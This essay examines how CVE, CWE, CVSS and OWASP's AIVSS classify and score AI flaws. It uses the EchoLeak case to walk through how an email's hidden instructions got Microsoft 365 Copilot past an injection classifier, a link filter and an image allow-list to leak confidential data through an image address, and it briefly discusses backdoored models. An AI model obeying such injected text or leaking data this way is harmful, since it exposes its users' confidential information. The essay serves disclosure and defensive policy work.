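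The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) normally give the supplier the first opportunity to assign a CVE number. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, the programme can direct another authority to assign one. An authority that discloses a number must publish the record within 72 hours. The programme doesn't prescribe how long a researcher should wait before disclosing a flaw publicly.

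Under the same rules, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers "conditions or behaviors" that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an implicit one, which is broad enough to include some language model behavior.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using the mail and files its user can open. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a group of security researchers, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending one email. Ravia (2025) gives the group's own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

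The email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and its retrieval component selected that email along with internal documents. Copilot then followed the instructions and put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

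*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an email got past Microsoft's three defences against this kind of attack. The email's wording got past a classifier meant to detect injected instructions. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed one way of writing them. Copilot could load images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request.

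The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) shows that Microsoft reserved the number CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April and published the record on 11 June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Microsoft completed the repair in May. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5 (high).

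The record doesn't describe the repair. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside text. It also reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. These changes affect the surrounding software and the model's inputs, and would still apply if Microsoft replaced the model.

EchoLeak has no known victim, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft in a production system. Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's post, describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The main novelty was that the user didn't have to click on anything.

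The CVE number was less useful to customers than usual. The record lists no version number because Copilot exists only as a hosted service, so customers had nothing to compare with their inventories. They could still use the record to decide whether to search old logs for suspicious image requests.

### The case in three catalogues

| Catalogue | Entry | Part of the case it covers |
|---|---|---|
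| CWE | CWE-74, Injection (Microsoft's choice) | Outside text acts as a command in another component |
| CWE | CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting (a closer match) | The model fails to tell outside text from the operator's instructions |
| ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), in its indirect form | The email |
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure, Improper Output Handling | The cause, the loss and the unsafe image address |

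The ATLAS number comes from Cohesity, a data security vendor that cites EchoLeak as an example. The OWASP row lists only names because the numbers change between editions.

The more specific CWE entry for prompt injection already existed when Microsoft chose the general one for EchoLeak. A researcher submitted it in June 2024, and MITRE included it in version 4.16 after feedback from a working group on AI, according to CIRCL (2024). In *CWE-1427*, MITRE explicitly allows the entry to be used for real vulnerabilities. Yet GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists only 19 CVE records that cite it, the latest for a GitLab flaw in October 2026. A count of prompt injections based on this entry will miss EchoLeak, which is another reason to distrust low counts.

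The definition of CWE-1427 also attributes the weakness to how a product constructs its prompts. This implies a better construction would solve the problem, but none is known.

EchoLeak needed confidential data, text from a stranger and a way to send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The simplest control would have been to stop the program that displays Copilot's answers from loading images from addresses the model has written. This control is ordinary code, so a tester could confirm that it works without writing a persuasive email. The user might still click on a link, so the program should also show links only to a fixed list of sites, which should exclude services that forward requests elsewhere.

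Keeping external emails and internal files out of the same context would also have stopped the attack, but it would have restricted legitimate use more, because an employee who asks for a summary of negotiations with a supplier needs both. Reddy and Gujral also suggest tagging external text, but this would only have made the attack less likely to succeed.

### Bugs, design flaws and model behaviour

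EchoLeak combined a bug in the surrounding software, a flaw in how Microsoft assembled the system, and a tendency of the model. These three weaknesses need different repairs, and the CVE rules treat them differently.

| Flaw | Example from EchoLeak | CVE number? | Who must fix it | What a fix is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the surrounding software | The filter misses one way of writing links | Yes, if it has a security impact | The software's supplier | Corrected code |
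| Flaw in how the system is assembled | A stranger's email and internal files share a context with a way out | Yes, for a publicly available product | Whoever assembled the system | Fewer rights, or a closed path |
| Behaviour of the model | The model follows instructions in an email | Usually not on its own | The model provider, with limits set by the application's builder | Retraining, which makes the behaviour rarer |

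Software bugs require the least change to established security standards. If a program runs code hidden in a model file, its supplier can change the loader, release a new version and test the repair with the malicious file. The CVE record works as it does for any other software.

Whether a design flaw is treated as a vulnerability and gets a CVE number depends largely on who built the system. The CVE Program advises its numbering authorities against assigning numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, so the company's own assistant wouldn't get one, even if it had exactly the same flaw as Copilot. If the company had bought the assistant and it sent mail without approval by default, the supplier might have to accept that default as a vulnerability, because the rules recommend this for default settings with surprising security effects. If the assistant required approval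 by default and the company turned that requirement off despite a clear warning, the supplier normally wouldn't have to accept this as a vulnerability.

Model behaviour is the hardest to classify. If an assistant invents a payment date with no attacker involved, that is a mistake, but the rules discourage assigning a CVE number to mistakes that have no security impact. Obeying a hidden instruction does have a security impact, which raises the question of whether the flaw belongs to the model or to the application.

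A rule on shared functionality helps here, although it doesn't mention AI. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functions, the authority has to check whether those functions can be used securely. If so, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own number; otherwise, one number covers them all. When in doubt, the rules recommend separate numbers.

A language model can safely read an invoice containing malicious instructions if it has no tools and no access to confidential data. By this reasoning, the model can be used securely, so the vulnerability identifier belongs to the application that gave it too much access. Microsoft's record is consistent with this reasoning, since it names Copilot and no model. The reasoning is weaker for open-ended agents, because their purpose is to combine outside text with broad access.

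A deliberately planted back door is an exception. The rules allow authorities to treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability, so a poisoned model could get its own vulnerability number. The provider would then have to withdraw the model or train a clean one.

### Why retraining is not a patch

Suppose a researcher finds a type of hidden instruction that the assistant's model follows in 40 percent of attempts. The provider retrains the model, and the rate falls to 2 percent. That is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker would still get through. A CVE record should name the fixed version where there is one, but "fixed in version 5" would be misleading here. Stating both rates, the number of attempts and the type of attack would be more accurate.

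The rates also apply only to the attacks the provider tried. A reviewer can read the changed lines in a code patch and see which inputs they affect, but nobody can inspect a retrained model this way. A reworded attack may therefore work as well as it did before retraining.

Retraining may also unintentionally change other behaviour. For example, a model trained to ignore malicious instructions in documents may also stop quoting the reference number a supplier asked for. The company therefore has to repeat its tests on ordinary work as well as on attacks, while a small code patch usually needs a much narrower check.

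A provider can add a filter within hours to block a known attack while it works on a better repair, much as web firewalls block attacks on unpatched software. But the filter leaves the underlying behaviour unchanged, and an attacker can look for wording that gets past it.

The CVE Program's rules are ambiguous about what should happen then. An authority normally shouldn't treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability. Under that rule, bypassing Microsoft's classifier would not by itself have qualified for a CVE number. But authorities may also treat the insecurity left by an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability. If Microsoft had repaired EchoLeak only by improving the classifier, the next successful email could have fallen under either rule. The second seems more appropriate, because the customer would again be exposed to the theft that the supplier said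 it had fixed.

Vulnerabilities are harder to repair in downloaded models. Microsoft could repair Copilot for every customer at once because it runs the service. The provider of a downloadable model can publish a better version but can't remove the old one from other people's computers. Ordinary software has this problem too, since many users never install updates, but updating a fine-tuned model takes more work. Users usually have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version and test the result, instead of applying a small correction. Attackers can also keep the old model and use it to rehearse attacks on companies that haven't switched.

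### What CVSS leaves out

Both scores for EchoLeak use CVSS version 3.1, whose base score combines how easy an attack is to carry out with the harm it does to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Microsoft and NVD agreed that an attacker could carry out the attack over a network without an account or any action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality was high. They disagreed about scope and integrity. Anyone can use the published formula to calculate how much each choice changes the score.

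| Rating of EchoLeak | Score |
|---|---|
| NVD's rating | 7.5 |
| The same, with changed scope | 8.6 |
| The same, with changed scope and a low loss of integrity (Microsoft's rating) | 9.3 |
| NVD's rating, with high attack complexity | 5.9 |

Scope is "changed" if a flaw in one component harms something beyond that component's security authority. This boundary is hard to locate in an assistant. Microsoft evidently regarded the stolen data as lying outside the vulnerable component. NVD treated everything as one system, which is also defensible because Copilot had permission to read the files. The disagreement over scope alone changes the score by 1.1 points.

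CVSS 4.0 replaces the Scope metric with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems. These ratings are better suited to cases where one agent passes a malicious instruction to another. The assessor still has to decide where the boundary between the systems lies.

Attack complexity is a poor fit because a model can respond differently to the same input. In version 3.1, low complexity means that the attacker can expect repeatable success. If the assistant obeys one hidden instruction in twenty, an assessor could reasonably rate the complexity as high, since most attempts fail. But an attacker can send dozens of invoices at almost no cost, so at least one will probably succeed. Rating the complexity as high could lower EchoLeak's score by 1.6 points, as the last row shows. When scoring such a flaw, assessors should state the success rate and how many attempts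 a realistic attacker could make.

CVSS also rates the privileges an attacker needs beforehand. For EchoLeak the rating is "none", which is correct but leaves out Copilot's privileges, which mattered most. The possible loss depended on what Copilot could read, so an attack through a finance director's account could reveal far more than one through a trainee's. Customers can adjust a CVSS score to their own environment, but the published base score is the same for both accounts.

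The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated EchoLeak under a different scheme, SSVC, which sorts flaws into categories. It recorded no known exploitation, an attack that could be automated, and total technical impact. These categories avoid some of the false precision of a score but, like a score, don't include how often the attack works.

### Calculating an AIVSS score

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, AIVSS, is meant to account for what an agent can do. It was still at version 0.8 in mid-2026, according to Spektion (2026), a security vendor. OWASP starts with the CVSS 4.0 score and adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

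```
uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat
AIVSS  = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation
```

The assessor scores each of ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat value is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation value is 1 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

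Suppose the hidden-instruction flaw in the company assistant has a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.0. A researcher has demonstrated the flaw, and no protection exists yet.

| Factor | The company assistant | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Sends mail without approval | 1 |
| Tools | Can only query payments and send mail | 0.5 |
| Natural language | The clerk's sentences lead directly to tool calls | 1 |
| Context | Uses a limited set of documents | 0.5 |
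| Variable behaviour | Output varies, with weak limits | 1 |
| Opacity | Logs record calls but not the reasons for them | 0.5 |
| Memory | Lasts for one session | 0.5 |
| Changing identity, other agents, self-modification | None | 0 each |

The factors add up to 5, so the uplift is 3 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.455. Adding this to 7.0 gives 8.455, which rounds to 8.5. This score is rated "High" in AIVSS, the same rating that 7.0 has in CVSS.

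If the company requires a clerk to approve each email, autonomy falls to 0, but the score falls only from 8.5 to 8.2. Perfectly traceable logs would instead lower it to 8.3, although logs don't stop invoices from leaving. Equal weights make sense when there are no data to justify others, but here they give prevention and record-keeping similar credit.

The company could instead count the approval step as a mitigation. If the assessor considers it strong, the score is multiplied by 0.67 and falls from 8.5 to 5.7. The same approval step therefore lowers the score by 0.3 or 2.8 points, depending on where the assessor enters it. With strong mitigation, no flaw can score above 6.7, so even the worst is rated "Medium". A flaw can also score below its original CVSS score, which OWASP describes as the baseline floor. OWASP calls the multiplier provisional and plans to calibrate it with data from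 real use.

To test the weights on OWASP's ten worked examples, suppose autonomy and tools count double, since a misled agent can do little harm without them. The weighted sum is then divided by 12 instead of 10. Nine of the ten scores change by at most 0.2, and none of those nine moves to another severity band. Most of the flaws in the examples already have high CVSS scores, so the factors have little room to change the result.

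The exception is an assistant that an attacker gradually steers towards inaccurate answers. This vulnerability has a CVSS score of 2.1. OWASP's weights raise it to 7.1 ("High"), while the alternative weights give 6.6 ("Medium"). OWASP uses this case to illustrate the value of AIVSS, but its result depends more than any other on the untested choice of weights. A score of 7.1 also seems hard to justify because the agent in the example has no relevant tools.

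The examples also show that AIVSS separates flaws less clearly than CVSS. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, with three rated critical, while their AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10, with seven rated critical. This makes it harder for a security team to decide what to repair first. OWASP advises users to compare bands and ignore small differences, but this doesn't help when most flaws are in the top band.

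OWASP's accompanying advice is more useful than its numbers. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before working on the technical flaw. A company can follow that advice without calculating a score. The list of factors is a good set of questions for a design review, but a contract shouldn't yet depend on a particular AIVSS value.

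### Whether AI flaws need their own reporting system

Under the CVE rules in force since 25 August 2026, a numbering authority must not assign or refuse a CVE number solely because a product uses AI. The principle dates from the 2024 rules. At a workshop that October, the CVE Program (2024) summed up the change as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" Authorities still had to decide which AI flaws were vulnerabilities. The programme's AI working group drew up a survey on the question, according to December notes from the CVE Program (2024). It later drafted a position for the board, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*.

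Under the current rules, a numbering authority that can't reach a clear decision after a serious effort should assign a number, so that people can at least refer to the problem. But in its guidance for a pilot with AI researchers as numbering authorities, the CVE Program says they should not assign a number if a flaw affects only unsupported installations or has no meaningful relevance to security in practice.

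In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed a separate system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. It called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and better ways to pass a report on to everyone the flaw affects. It also called for providers to accept reports on a broad range of flaws.

There is a good case for a shared system to report flaws in AI models. Suppose a researcher finds a wording that misleads models from five providers. The CVE procedure directs the researcher to the supplier of a particular product, and some of the five may accept only reports of conventional software bugs. A shared system could notify all five and the companies that build on their models. It could also accept reports of dangerous or discriminatory answers, which often have no security impact as the CVE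 rules define it. Zafran's *No CVE No Problem* argues that the lack of identifiers for AI-specific problems delays repairs, though Zafran sells security products and gives no figures for the delay.

Another reason to keep ordinary model behaviour out of CVE is that the programme could probably not keep up if every wording that misleads a model received a number. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites a forecast of 70,135 new records in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. Participants at the programme's July conference on AI also reported sharply higher workloads, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026).

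But a second register would have to solve the same counting problem. Ten paraphrases of one hidden instruction could count as one flaw or ten. Under the CVE rules, vulnerabilities are separate if a supplier can fix each independently, but this test gives no clear answer when one round of retraining affects thousands of behaviours. Security teams would also have to watch two registers, and EchoLeak would belong in both. Many companies' tools already read CVE records, so if a flaw appeared only in the new register, fewer of the people who could act on it might learn about it.

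Disclosing vulnerabilities is also harder for AI systems. Researchers normally wait for a patch before publishing the details, because publication then does less harm. If retraining only lowers an attack's success rate, there may never be a safe date to publish the exact wording of the prompt. But keeping everything secret would leave customers unable to protect themselves. A reasonable compromise is to publish the affected models, the type of attack and the measured success rates by a fixed date, and to give the exact wording only to providers and qualified testers.

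Bugs and design flaws in products should therefore stay in CVE, even when a model is part of the attack. Model behaviour that affects many products is better suited to a separate report that links to the CVE numbers of any applications in which it causes a security flaw. The report should list the model version and the number of attempts the researcher made. If the provider then retrains the model, someone else can repeat the test and see how much has changed.
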